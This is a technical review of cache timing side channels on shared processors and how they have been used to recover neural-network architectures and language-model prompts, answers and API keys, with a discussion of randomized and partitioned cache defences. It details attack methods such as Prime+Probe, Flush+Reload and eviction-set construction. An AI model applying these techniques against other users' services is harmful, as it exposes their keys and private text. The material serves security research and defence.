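# Cache timing leaks in neural-network inference, and randomized versus partitioned caches as defences

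## How a shared cache leaks through timing

In a cache timing attack, one program learns what another is doing by timing its own memory accesses. This works because programs on one processor usually share a cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, and each program's activity changes what the others find there. *Randomized Caches in Hardware* (Wang, Kosak and colleagues, 2026) looks back on two decades of such attacks, which have exposed cryptographic keys, keystrokes and other user behaviour. Researchers have also used cache timing to recover the architecture of a neural network and the text that a language model was processing. Computer architects have responded with redesigned caches, such as ScatterCache and DAWG.

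### Lines, sets and ways

A cache sits on the processor chip, close to the cores, while main memory sits on separate chips and takes far longer to read. Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, timed 100,000 reads from each on a desktop computer. Nearly every read from the smallest and nearest cache took 44 clock cycles, including measurement overhead. Over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took fewer than 200. A program with a good clock can therefore tell whether its data was in the cache (a hit) or not (a miss). Chip makers can't close this gap without losing the speed advantage that caches are built to provide.

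Data enters and leaves the cache in fixed-size blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes long. To find a line quickly, the hardware divides the cache into sets and maps each address to exactly one of them, so it has to search only that set. Each set has a fixed number of slots, called ways, and each occupied way carries a tag that identifies which line of memory it holds. On a read, the cache compares all the tags in the set at once. If none matches, it fetches the line from memory and evicts a line from the set to make room. A replacement policy determines which line it evicts. The textbook policy evicts the line that has gone unused longest, but recent Intel processors use undocumented policies that adapt to the workload (Vila, Köpf and Morales, 2018, *Theory and Practice of Finding Eviction Sets*).

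A 2 MB cache with 16 ways and 64-byte lines holds 2,097,152 ÷ 64 = 32,768 lines. Each set has 16 lines, so there are 2,048 sets. The hardware takes the set number directly from the address. The lowest 6 bits (2⁶ = 64) give the byte's offset within its line, the next 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048) give the set, and the remaining higher bits form the tag.

Byte 1,000,010 of memory, for instance, lies 10 bytes into line number 15,625. Dividing 15,625 by 2,048 gives 7 with a remainder of 1,289, so the line belongs in set 1,289 and its tag is 7. Adding 131,072 bytes (128 KB, or 2,048 × 64) to the address leaves the set unchanged and raises the tag to 8. Every 128 KB of memory therefore contributes one line to set 1,289, and all those lines compete for its 16 ways. The table of Intel caches in *Slice+Slice Baby* (Morgan, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives these same dimensions for the second-level cache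 of a fast core in the i9-14900K.

That cache serves a single core. The first-level cache (L1) and usually the second (L2) are private to a core, while the last-level cache (LLC), the largest on the chip, is shared between cores. An LLC hit takes 22 to 39 cycles longer than an L1 hit, according to Intel figures that Yarom and Falkner cite, but it is still easy to distinguish from a slower memory access. Large LLCs are divided into slices. A hash of the address selects the slice, and the set bits then select the set within it. Intel does not publish the hash function.

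On many chips the LLC is inclusive, meaning it holds a copy of everything in the private caches, and evicting a line from the LLC also evicts it from them. A program on one core can therefore evict data from another core's private cache. Intel stopped using inclusive LLCs in its server processors with the Skylake-SP generation, but the leak remains because those chips track the lines in private caches in a shared directory. The directory has its own sets and ways, and evicting an entry from it also evicts the private copy.

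### Three kinds of observation

*Bespoke Cache Enclaves* (Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi) sorts cache timing attacks by whether the attacker and victim must share cache sets, memory, or only cache space.

Prime+Probe works wherever the two programs use the same cache sets. The attacker fills all the ways of one set with its own lines, lets the victim run, then reads those lines again and times each read. If every read is fast, the victim did not use the set. A slow read means that the victim loaded a line into the set and evicted one of the attacker's. The attacker learns which set the victim used, but not which address. In the 2 MB cache, activity in set 1,289 could come from any of the victim's lines that map to that set, which lie 128 KB apart in memory.

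That is often enough, because programs keep their data in compact blocks. The standard example is AES, a cipher whose older software versions look up table entries at positions that depend on the secret key. Tables of 8 KB occupy 128 lines, which map to as many as 128 different sets. An attacker who sees which of these sets the victim touched knows roughly which entries it read. Repeating the measurement also shows when each set was active.

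Flush+Reload gives more detailed information but requires the attacker and victim to share the same physical pages of memory. Operating systems create such sharing by keeping a single copy of a software library for all the programs that use it, and some systems also merge identical pages belonging to different virtual machines (simulated computers that run side by side on one physical machine). Each program can read the shared pages but cannot change what the others read. The attacker uses a processor instruction to remove one shared line from the cache, waits, and then times its own reload of that line. A fast reload shows that the victim used the line in the meantime, since only the victim's use can have brought it back into the cache.

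The attacker can distinguish individual 64-byte cache lines, even when they fall in the same set. Yarom and Falkner used the method to watch which parts of the encryption program GnuPG ran and in what order, which depends on the secret key of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. From a single signature or decryption, they recovered an average of 98.7% of the key bits when both programs ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines. The machines were otherwise idle, which makes the attack easier. Even then, the attacker misses any access by the victim that coincides with the attacker's own reload.

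An occupancy channel requires the least from the attacker, who fills all or much of the cache and later counts how many of those lines have been evicted. In the 2 MB example, the count is between 0 and 32,768 and doesn't show where in the cache the victim's data went. *SLAC* (2026), a study of attacks on Apple processors, describes the method as easy to deploy and robust to noise, but much coarser in space and time than watching individual sets. Even so, Saileshwar and colleagues describe earlier work in which one web page identified the site open in another tab from the rise and fall of that site's cache use. A later version used only HTML and CSS, the languages of page content and layout, so it got past browser protections that restrict scripts and timers.

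### Why eviction sets are easy to find

To use Prime+Probe, an attacker first needs an eviction set, a group of its own addresses that map to the cache set it wants to watch. Vila and colleagues define a group of addresses as an eviction set for an address *x*, in a cache with *a* ways, if the group excludes *x* and at least *a* of its members map to the same set as *x*. A minimal eviction set has exactly *a* members, which is 16 in the worked example. Reading all of them evicts *x* if the replacement policy clears a set after *a* misses. Textbook policies do this, but recent Intel policies do so only in part, which makes the method less reliable but still usable.

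If programs could see physical addresses, an attacker could find addresses that share a cache set by starting anywhere and stepping forward 128 KB at a time. But the operating system gives each program virtual addresses and translates them to physical ones in pages, normally of 4 KB, so only the lowest 12 bits of an address stay the same. In the 2 MB cache, 6 of those bits are the offset, so the attacker controls 6 of the 11 set bits but does not know the other 5.

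Hiding 5 bits from the attacker gives little protection, because an address that matches on the visible bits still has a 1 in 32 chance of falling in the wanted set. In the general case given by Vila and colleagues, the attacker controls γ of the *c* set bits and the cache has 2ˢ slices, so two addresses that match on the controlled bits collide with probability 2^(γ−c−s). For an Intel chip with 8 slices of 1,024 sets each, that probability is 1 in 128. If the system allows huge pages of 2 MB, the attacker can see every set bit and the probability rises to 1 in 8. If the attacker controlled no set bits, it would be 1 in 8,192.

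In the worked example, 512 pages (2 MB of memory) contain on average the 16 addresses that the attacker needs. The attacker can then separate these from the rest by timing whether a group of addresses evicts a test line. Vila and colleagues recognised this as a case of group testing, the problem of finding a few infected blood samples by testing pooled ones. Their method needs a number of memory accesses proportional to the number of candidate addresses, while the best earlier methods needed a number proportional to the square of the candidate count.

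All of this depends on the mapping from address to set staying fixed. Two addresses that collide now will collide in an hour, whoever uses them, so each successful test adds to a stock of knowledge that keeps its value. And the work has become very quick:

- On a Google cloud server busy with other customers' work, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, built eviction sets for all 57,344 sets of the LLC in 2.4 minutes on average. They estimated at least 14.6 hours for the methods available before.
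- Tofigh, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing CPU Cache Utilization in Cloud VMs with Accurate Cache Abstraction*, did the same number in about 31 seconds on a Google virtual machine, by running the search in parallel. They were not attacking anyone; they wanted the machine to schedule its own work around crowded parts of the cache.
- Morgan and colleagues needed 0.7 seconds for the entire LLC of an Intel i7-9850H, a much smaller chip than the servers.

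The physical memory behind a program's addresses sometimes changes, and old eviction sets then stop working. Tofigh and colleagues saw this happen over several hours in one Google data centre but not in another. Rebuilding the sets takes half a minute, so they recommend doing it at least once an hour.

### The threat model

In *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*, Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues (2026) set out what they call a standard model for secure caches, in which the attacker runs ordinary code without administrator rights. The attacker can read its own memory freely, time those reads to the cycle, flush lines in its own address space, and build eviction sets. It tries to learn about the victim's secret from the pattern of the victim's memory accesses. The model excludes a corrupted hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and leaks through other hardware, such as the memory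 bus or speculative execution.

When the target is a neural network, the victim is an inference service, a program that runs a trained network to answer requests. The attacker is another security domain (any program, virtual machine or customer that should learn nothing about the service) on the same core, chip or graphics processor (GPU). GPUs have their own cache hierarchies, which have also been attacked.

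The channels available to an attacker depend on which caches and memory it shares with the victim. Programs on the same core share its private caches as well as the LLC, while programs on different cores share only the LLC. According to Zhao and colleagues, cloud companies generally keep different customers off the same core at the same time and have switched off the merging of memory pages between them. Without shared pages, one customer cannot use Flush+Reload against another. Prime+Probe and occupancy measurements on the LLC still work because they need neither a shared core nor shared memory. On a personal computer or a company's own server, programs still share libraries, so Flush+Reload remains possible.

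Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker can trigger the victim's computation by sending it requests. An inference service with a public interface meets this condition because it accepts requests from strangers. Such services may also share hardware with other customers. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how model providers rent accelerators in other companies' data centres, where customers share network segments, equipment racks and, in some configurations, physical hosts.

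### Evidence from public clouds

Cloud companies have doubted that these attacks work outside a laboratory. Zhao and colleagues report that Amazon dismisses Prime+Probe on the LLC as impractical in its security paper for EC2, its virtual-machine rental service. There was some reason for doubt, because an attacker must first get onto the victim's machine, one among thousands, and then pick out the victim's accesses from everyone else's. A research team managed an attack on EC2 in 2015, but it relied on huge pages, inclusive caches and long undisturbed runs, a combination that modern clouds do not offer.

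Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, studied how an attacker can get onto the same machine as a victim in Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' code in short-lived containers (sealed packages of a program and its libraries) and chooses the machines itself. By learning how the service spreads containers over machines, they managed to share a machine with at least one of the victim's containers every time, in three American data centres. In one centre they reached all of the victim's containers, in another nearly all, and in the largest between 61% and 90%, depending on the victim's account. There they occupied 904 of at least 1,702 machines at once, at an estimated cost of 23 dollars. They reported the findings to Google in August 2023, and Google classed them as an abuse risk.

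Noise made the attack harder on Cloud Run, where an average LLC set received 11.5 accesses per millisecond from unrelated activity, against 0.29 on a quiet laboratory machine. Existing methods for building an eviction set succeeded at least 97% of the time in the laboratory but only 3% to 56% of the time on Cloud Run. Zhao and colleagues used faster methods, which gave the noise less time to interfere, to attack a victim that was signing messages with ECDSA, a common digital-signature scheme. They extracted a median of 81% of the bits of its nonce, a one-time secret number that can reveal the signing key. The attack took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time to reach the victim's machine.

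Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, combine the two halves and present the result as the first demonstration of leakage between customers on the public Cloud Run service. Their attack shows that the channel exists in a working cloud. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the victim was a signature program with a known flaw, running on an ordinary processor, and the program's regular memory accesses helped the attackers find the right cache sets.

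Evidence from other providers is more limited. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) placed containers from different accounts on the same machine in Microsoft's Azure Functions, but did not extract any data. Tofigh and colleagues monitored the LLC from inside one virtual machine at each of three providers for 24 hours. On the Amazon and Google machines, they measured steady evictions above the level of an idle host, which points to activity by other customers. The Azure machine was quiet except for a brief spike. One machine per provider is a small sample, but the Amazon and Google results suggest that customers' cache activity there routinely affects other customers.

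A customer can avoid the leak by renting a whole machine. Shao and colleagues found that the cheapest such machine cost 323 dollars a month at Amazon and 444 at Microsoft, over ten times the price of the same work on a shared service. Customers who keep sharing need a defence in the cache itself, and designers have tried randomization and partitioning. ScatterCache randomizes the cache by using a secret key to compute where each line may go, so an attacker can no longer predict which addresses collide. DAWG partitions the cache by giving each security domain its own part, so no domain's accesses can push out another's lines.

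## Recovering a network's architecture from cache activity

Older AES programs leak because the table entries they read depend on the secret key. Neural networks leak their architecture because the memory accesses of their matrix arithmetic depend on it, rather than on the contents of a request. The architecture is the number, type and size of a network's layers and the connections between them, while the weights are the values that training has set inside those layers. An inference service runs the same layers in the same order for nearly every request, so it repeats the same accesses.

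### From layer dimensions to block counts

Convolutional layers are the main component of many image-recognition networks. One example layer takes as input a grid of 56 by 56 positions, with 64 numbers at each, one per channel. The layer has 128 filters, each a 3 by 3 window of weights that spans all 64 channels. It slides every filter across the grid one position at a time (a stride of 1), and a border of zeros one position wide (a padding of 1) keeps the output at 56 by 56. At each of the 3,136 positions, the layer multiplies the 576 numbers under the window (3 × 3 × 64) by each filter's 576 weights and adds up the products.

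Software commonly does all of this as one matrix multiplication. It copies each window into a row of one matrix and each filter's weights into a column of another. The layer then becomes a 3,136 by 576 matrix times a 576 by 128 matrix.

At four bytes per number, the first matrix takes about 7 MB, too much for a core's private cache. Matrix libraries therefore cut the work into blocks that fit, and finish each block before loading the next. The matrix dimensions and the block size determine the number of blocks, and anyone can look up the block size in an open-source library.

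Suppose the blocks measure 256 in every direction. The program then covers the inner dimension of 576 in three passes, two of length 256 and one of length 64. An attacker who counts three passes learns only that the dimension lies between 513 and 768, because every size in that range takes three passes.

The attacker can narrow the inner dimension's range of 513 to 768 by timing the last pass, which covers 64 numbers instead of 256 and takes about a quarter as long. This suggests a value near 576. If the filters are square, as they nearly always are, the inner dimension equals the number of input channels times the square of the filter's width. The attacker knows from the previous layer that there are 64 channels, so the possible values are 64, 256, 576, 1,024 and so on. Only 576 is in the range, so the filters must be 3 wide.

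The 3,136 rows take 13 passes, as would any number from 3,073 to 3,328. If the output grid is square, it must be 56 or 57 positions wide. A 3 by 3 filter with equal padding on both sides cannot turn a 56-wide input into a 57-wide output, so the output must be 56 wide. The 128 columns fit in a single pass, as would any number up to 256, so the layer could have any number of filters up to 256.

### Cache Telepathy

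In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas used this reasoning for what they call the first cache attack on modern neural networks running on general-purpose processors. They studied OpenBLAS, an open-source matrix library. Before it multiplies two matrices, OpenBLAS uses one routine to copy a block of the first into a buffer and another to copy the second in narrow strips. The attacker watches the cache lines that hold the code of these routines to see when the victim runs each one, without using the contents of the matrices.

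The pattern of calls repeats with each pass over the inner dimension. Within one repetition, the number of block copies equals the number of row blocks, and the number of strip copies equals the number of column strips. One trace in Yan and colleagues' paper has one block copy, then 11 strip copies, then two more block copies, so the matrix had three row blocks and 11 column strips.

Timing then supplies the size of the incomplete blocks. OpenBLAS doesn't leave a small remainder for the end but divides what is left equally between the last two passes. With blocks of 256, it would process the inner dimension of 576 as 256, 160 and 160. The attacker estimates the dimension as

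(passes − 2) × block size + 2 × (time of last pass ÷ time of full pass) × block size.

For the worked layer this gives 256 + 2 × 0.625 × 256 = 576. The formula requires at least one full pass for comparison, so when a dimension is no more than twice the block size, the attacker gets only a range. The strips are much narrower than the blocks (24 columns in the build that Yan and colleagues describe), and the attack recovered the number of filters almost exactly for every layer. The 128 filters of the worked layer would take six strips, which puts the number of filters between 121 and 144.

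The attacker finds the number of layers by counting the matrix multiplications. Some networks have shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The addition takes time, so a longer pause between two multiplications marks where a shortcut ends. The shortcut must start at a layer whose output has the same dimensions, since the network can add only matrices of equal size. Other features leave weaker traces or none. Pooling (shrinking the grid by merging neighbouring positions) changes the matrix sizes in the same way as a stride of more than one, so the attacker cannot tell them apart.

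Yan and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard image-recognition networks, each running on a single thread of a four-core workstation. The attacking process ran on a different core under the same operating system. They tested each network with OpenBLAS and with MKL, Intel's closed-source library, whose block sizes they worked out by experiment. They used both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe.

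Many layers in ResNet-50 were too small to measure exactly, so recovering their sizes depended heavily on the design rules. For one layer, the measurements put the number of positions between 524 and 1,536, while the layer before it had about 3,072. Pooling or striding divides the number of positions by the square of a whole number, and only division by four gives a result in that range. The result, 768, is close to the true value of 784.

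Yan and colleagues report the following numbers of candidate architectures:

| Library and method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The attack failed in one case, ResNet-50 on MKL with Prime+Probe. MKL handles small matrices with a simpler loop that skips the copying, and Prime+Probe was too noisy to track this loop. Without the last of the network's four kinds of module, 41,472 candidate architectures would remain.

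The starting number of candidates depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know. Yan and colleagues allow 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter widths, or 352 combinations per layer. VGG-16 has five distinct kinds of layer, so the table gives 352⁵, or 5.4 × 10¹². The 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy* started from more than 10³⁵ for VGG and also ended at 16. The number left at the end is a better measure of the attack, because it determines how many networks the attacker must train to find the right one. At two GPU-days per network and 3 dollars an hour, Yan and colleagues put the cost at about 2,000 dollars for 16 candidates, 74,000 for 512 and 884,000 for 6,144.

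### Watching the framework instead of the arithmetic

Developers usually build networks in a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which calls the matrix library for them. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepRecon, an attack that monitors the framework itself. DeepRecon uses Flush+Reload on the TensorFlow functions that start each kind of operation, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a merge of two branches. It counts operations of eight kinds and records their order.

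The researchers tested the attack on 13 image-recognition networks. VGG19 has 62 such operations and ResNet50 about 173, and the counts were off by one to about three on average, even when the attacker saw the network process only one input. The errors fell in different places each time, so they were probably noise. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to identify the network from its counts. Over repeated trials, the classifiers picked the right network about 90% of the time on average, and the right one of five families 99% of the time.

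DeepRecon does not reveal the dimensions of the layers, and Yan and colleagues call it less powerful than their own attack for that reason. However, it does detect operations that involve no matrix multiplication. The functions it monitors run on the CPU even when a GPU does the arithmetic, so according to Hong and colleagues the choice of hardware does not affect the attack.

Both attacks worked on well-known networks with familiar building blocks. In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could reconstruct an unusual design. (NAS stands for neural architecture search, the automated search for a good architecture.) Their attacker records which operations the framework runs, in what order, and how long each one takes. The order alone is ambiguous where a network branches, because an addition shows that two branches meet but not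 where they split. The attacker therefore generates every layout that fits the sequence, then discards those whose dimensions do not fit the measured times and call counts.

The first target was MalConv, which detects malicious software from a program's raw bytes. The recorded sequence of operations fitted 20 layouts. The attacker had already timed the same operations at many sizes, and with these sizes only one of the 20 layouts could produce an output of the right dimensions.

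The second target, ProxylessNAS-CPU, was an image-recognition network found by automated search. It is too deep for an attacker to list every layout, so Hong and colleagues first looked for groups of operations that recur in the trace. They found nine candidate blocks, which could be combined into 180,224 layouts, and then used call counts and timings to rule out all but one. In one layer, for example, the attacker counted 143 calls to a routine that runs about once per channel. Layers usually have an even number of channels, so the likely values were 142 and 144. The true number was 144.

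Both reconstructions matched the original exactly. The second took 12 hours of processor time, compared with about 40,000 GPU-hours for a search from scratch. But the attacker had a lot of help, since it used the same version of the framework as the victim, and for ProxylessNAS-CPU it also knew which kinds of layer the search could choose from and that blocks contained at most nine operations. Testing only two targets also gives little idea of how often the method would fail.

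Hong and colleagues present the attack as a cloud threat, with the attacker and victim in neighbouring virtual machines. But the attack, like DeepRecon, relies on Flush+Reload, which generally no longer works between customers of a public cloud.

### The weights, and the value of an architecture without them

None of these attacks recovers the weights. Hong and colleagues (2018) varied a network's inputs and weights, traced which lines of code ran, and found that the matrix multiplication ran the same code each time. They suspect that this is a general limit for attacks that watch a network's instructions, and that obtaining the weights would be as hard as reading arbitrary parts of the victim's memory.

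A more powerful attacker, one who controls the operating system, can also recover weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) does this against neural-network libraries running inside an SGX enclave, a protected region of memory on Intel processors. The attacker can interrupt the victim after each instruction to see which memory page it used. The threat model for secure caches excludes this level of control, and cache defences would not prevent the attack.

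A network's architecture can be valuable without the weights because good designs are expensive to find and often work for more than one task. A competitor can train a stolen design on its own data. Knowing the architecture also helps with other attacks. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a service and trains a copy on the answers. Yan and colleagues note that the usual method assumes the attacker knows the architecture. Methods for testing whether a particular record was in the training data also assume this.

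An attacker who learns the architecture can sometimes obtain most of the weights too. Many developers take a published network, keep most of its layers unchanged and retrain only the last few. DeepRecon can identify the published network and, if the attacker monitors the retraining, show how many layers are changing. The attacker can then download the weights of the unchanged layers. If a company has already published its architecture, these attacks reveal nothing new.

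### Defences in software

Yan and colleagues reject the simplest remedy, which is to stop multiplying in blocks, because the program would then make very poor use of the cache. Milder changes to the blocking make some dimensions only slightly harder to recover. Smaller matrices are better protected because the attacker gets only a range for their dimensions, but this gives little protection to layers with many filters or large inputs. Yan and colleagues instead suggest partitioned caches and new cache designs, which they expect to stop the attack while slowing the program moderately.

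*TENNOR* (2026) notes that hardware enclaves do not defend against most side channels. It describes data-oblivious programming, in which a program's memory accesses do not depend on its secret inputs, as a complement to enclaves. Ordinary matrix multiplication already behaves much like this, but its loop counts still reveal the matrix dimensions. To hide the architecture, a program would also have to do the same amount of work for layers of different sizes.

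Other defences add misleading activity. In 2018, Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network alongside ResNet50, so that the attacker saw the operations of both. The attacker's average number of errors rose from about 3 to between 1,283 and 2,211, and each run took 33% to 47% longer (23.8 to 26.3 seconds, up from 17.9). They also disguised the first 3 of the network's 16 blocks with extra layers and rearranged branches, which raised the errors only to about 29 and lengthened each run by 34%.

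Two years later, Hong and colleagues were more doubtful about decoys. An attacker who observes many requests can separate the real network from the noise by looking for the sequence that recurs. Randomly padding the matrices has the same weakness, because its effect averages out over many requests. Adding useless layers lengthens the reconstruction by a few hours, unless there are so many that the service itself becomes slow. Shuffling the order of independent operations would multiply the number of candidate architectures, but the program would need more memory for intermediate results. They discussed these four defences but did not measure their effects.

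*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) reports a much lower overhead. Its tool searches for a combination of changes that disguises a network while preserving what it computes. The tool made ResNet-18 look like a network that differed by 44 layers, and made a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 input and 93 output channels. Each disguise added about 2% to the running time. The result is encouraging for caches, but because the tool addresses side channels in general, it does not show how well the disguise would work against an attacker who counts calls in OpenBLAS over many requests.

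A model's owner can also use the leak to check whether someone else's service is running a copied architecture. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) does this by monitoring the same two copying routines in OpenBLAS.

### Compiled networks and language models

Newer software has removed some of the conditions that these attacks relied on. A deep-learning compiler such as TVM turns a network into a standalone program with its own matrix code, adapted to each layer. This leaves no shared library to watch with Flush+Reload and no standard routine to analyse in advance. Liu, Yuan and colleagues reviewed the existing attacks in *DeepCache* (2024) and concluded that none of them works on such programs. That includes GANRED, which needs no shared memory and builds a copy of the network step by step, comparing the copy's cache activity with the victim's.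 GANRED assumes that the same operation always produces similar cache activity, but a compiler may implement that operation differently in each network.

Compilers divide matrices into blocks that suit the cache, choosing the blocks according to the layer's dimensions. Each layer therefore has its own loop structure and a recognisable pattern of memory accesses over time. Liu and colleagues recorded these patterns with Prime+Probe and trained a model to match them to a database of known layers.

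The researchers tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18, which were not in its training data, using the TVM and Glow compilers. With measurements from the last-level cache (LLC), it identified at least 95% of layer types and 92% of layer dimensions and settings, and it made no errors on three of the four combinations of network and compiler. It was less accurate with measurements from the L1 cache, getting between 72% and 96% of the dimensions and settings right. The researchers think the LLC's many sets capture more information. The recovered dimensions narrowed the possible ways to connect the layers from more than 10 million to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. The attack reveals how the program arranges the weights in memory, but not their values.

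This is good evidence that the leak comes from blocking itself rather than a weakness in one library. It is weaker evidence about public clouds, because the experiment ran on a desktop processor and used huge pages to build its eviction sets.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a 2026 survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, still uses *Cache Telepathy* and *DeepCache* as main examples of cache attacks on networks. According to the survey, such attacks recover a network's parameters as well as its architecture. If "parameters" means the weights, this claim goes beyond what either work reports. The survey also lists threats to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as a research gap.

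*MoEcho* (2025) provides some evidence on language models, from DeepSeek-V2-Lite running on an AMD processor. This model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Measuring how much of the L1 instruction cache the model filled revealed when its linear layers started and ended, and similar measurements of the L2 cache distinguished matrix multiplications of different sizes. Both measurements require the attacker to share the victim's core, which cloud providers generally prevent.

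The mechanism behind *Cache Telepathy* thus still operates in a recent model, but *MoEcho* uses it to learn about the user's text, not to reconstruct an architecture. *I Know What You Said* (2025) has the same aim, and its cache attack succeeded on all ten language-model frameworks it tested on ordinary processors.

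## Recovering inputs and outputs from cache activity

An attacker can recover an input or output from cache activity only if the program reads from a memory address that depends on it. The loop counts that reveal a network's architecture are the same for every request, so they can't be used to learn what a user typed. Ordinary dense layers mostly don't meet the condition either, because they multiply every input by every weight, so the program reads all the weights in the same order whatever the input contains.

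In 2022, Wang, Hafiz and colleagues used Flush+Reload to record the cache activity of six image-recognition networks, then trained a classifier to work out from each recording which label the network had given its image (*Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks*). For MobileNet v1, which leaked the most, the success rate was 99% for telling a sensitive label from all the others and 75.6% for picking the right label among all the network's classes.

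Some of the tested networks adapt their architecture to the input, which makes a leak easy to explain. Others run identical layers for every image, so the differences must come from something subtler, perhaps how long each step takes. A label contains far less information than a page of text.

### Three lookups that depend on the text

Language models leak more because the text determines what they look up. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then generates its answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input.

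The model first replaces each token number with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The software copies this list from the token's row in a table instead of doing the full matrix multiplication, in which nearly every term would be zero. If a row holds 4,096 one-byte numbers, it fills 64 cache lines that no other token uses, and an attacker who detects activity in any of them knows the token. The model feeds its output back in as input, so these lookups reveal the answer as well as the prompt.

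An attacker who watches cache sets instead of individual lines would learn much less. If the rows line up with memory pages, each row covers 64 of the 2,048 sets in the 2 MB cache from the earlier example, which leaves 32 distinguishable positions. With a vocabulary of 128,000, about 4,000 tokens share each position.

Mixture-of-experts models add another lookup. In each expert layer, a small component called the router scores all the experts for each token, and the model runs only those with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 26 expert layers and runs 6 of the 64 experts in each layer per token, which allows about 75 million combinations in a single layer.

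*MoEcho* tested how closely the choice of experts follows the text. Prompts about the common cold and about haemophilia produced significantly different workloads for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. More similar topics left more similar traces, but prompts about liver cancer and about colon cancer still produced significantly different workloads for 85 experts.

The last lookup, called detokenization, happens after the model chooses a token. The model outputs only a number, and the software finds the matching text in a decode table. This lookup runs on the CPU even if a GPU has done all the other work.

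### Attacks on the embedding table

Two teams attacked the embedding table in 2025, both with Flush+Reload, which requires the attacker to share the memory pages that hold the table. On a personal computer or a company server, permission to read the model file can be enough. Many programs map the file into memory instead of copying it, so they share its pages as they share those of a software library.

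Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, attacked llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, on an Intel Comet Lake server processor with an NVIDIA 2070S GPU. Their main difficulty was the size of the model, whose own data quickly pushes embedding rows out of the cache. The attacker checks a list of tokens in turn. A longer list covers more of the vocabulary, but the attacker then often returns to a token after its embedding row has left the cache. The best compromise was a list of about 200 tokens.

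Researchers recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text in a single run by watching for the most common words. Many of these are words such as "and", "the" and "it", so the recovered tokens carry much less than 40% of the meaning.

API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services, were easier to recover. Adiletta and Sunar used keys made of random digits and the letters a to f, which the model splits into tokens from a small part of its vocabulary. Watching 250 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary would cover 86% of a key on average, but an entire key only 1.4% of the time. In practice, the attack recovered 80% to 90% of a key in one pass. Recovering all of it took 9 interactions when the attacker watched 400 tokens at a time, and 66 with 50 tokens.

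*I Know What You Said* reports much better results from the same table. Its attacker split the work among several threads to watch the entire vocabulary. The main tests used an Intel 13900K processor with an NVIDIA 3060 GPU and five models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Shorter tests on 12th- and 14th-generation Intel chips gave similar results. The recovered answers were 94.8% similar to the originals and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar, measured by edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another.

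Answers are easier to recover because the model generates tokens at regular intervals, while noise is spread evenly over time. A detection between the expected times is probably false, and an expected time with no detection probably means a missed token. A language model trained for the task made these corrections, but most of the text came from the cache. Without the language model, the match between the recovered and original answers fell by only about 10 percentage points.

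The attacker recovers a prompt's tokens without their order, because the model looks them all up almost simultaneously. To reconstruct the order, the researchers used a second language model, which was also given the recovered answer. This worked well for questions of about 20 tokens, but for passages of around 200 tokens, the match with the original fell to between 32% and 34%.

*I Know What You Said* also reports success rates of about 99% for both prompts and answers, based on similarity of meaning. The researchers set the threshold at the point where most of 100 volunteers thought a reconstruction had captured the private content. This test is lenient for prompts, because the second language model still passed 95.8% of the time when it was given only the recovered answer and no prompt tokens from the cache. Its character-level match was 55% without those tokens and 76% with them, so they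 mainly helped recover the exact wording.

Using a GPU does not necessarily prevent the attack. With default settings, nine of the ten frameworks remained vulnerable because they still looked up embeddings on the CPU. Only Hugging Face Transformers did the lookup on the GPU. CPU lookups may also explain the results of Adiletta and Sunar, who used llama.cpp, one of the nine vulnerable frameworks. They suspected instead that NVIDIA's unified memory was keeping a copy of the embedding table on the CPU side.

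The simplest defence is for each program to load its own copy of the model. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower and used about 32% more memory when two or more copies ran at once. The defence fails if the operating system later merges the identical pages. The researchers prefer access controls that let only chosen programs share the model's pages, but the frameworks lacked them. Public clouds are less exposed because their customers generally cannot share memory pages.

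### Inferring text from the choice of experts

*MoEcho* attacked DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a 12-core AMD Threadripper Pro processor and on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. During prefill, each expert processes all the prompt tokens the router sends it, so its running time shows how many it received. On the CPU, the researchers measured these times by monitoring how full the core's private caches were. The estimated workloads had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones.

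They used the experts' workloads to identify which of 116 illnesses a medical prompt mentioned. When prompts followed a known template, the attack was right 99.8% of the time. It would do much worse on free text. Even with a perfect record of the workloads, which a real attacker would not have, they identified the illness in only 56.5% of short, unstructured prompts, compared with the 0.9% expected from guessing.

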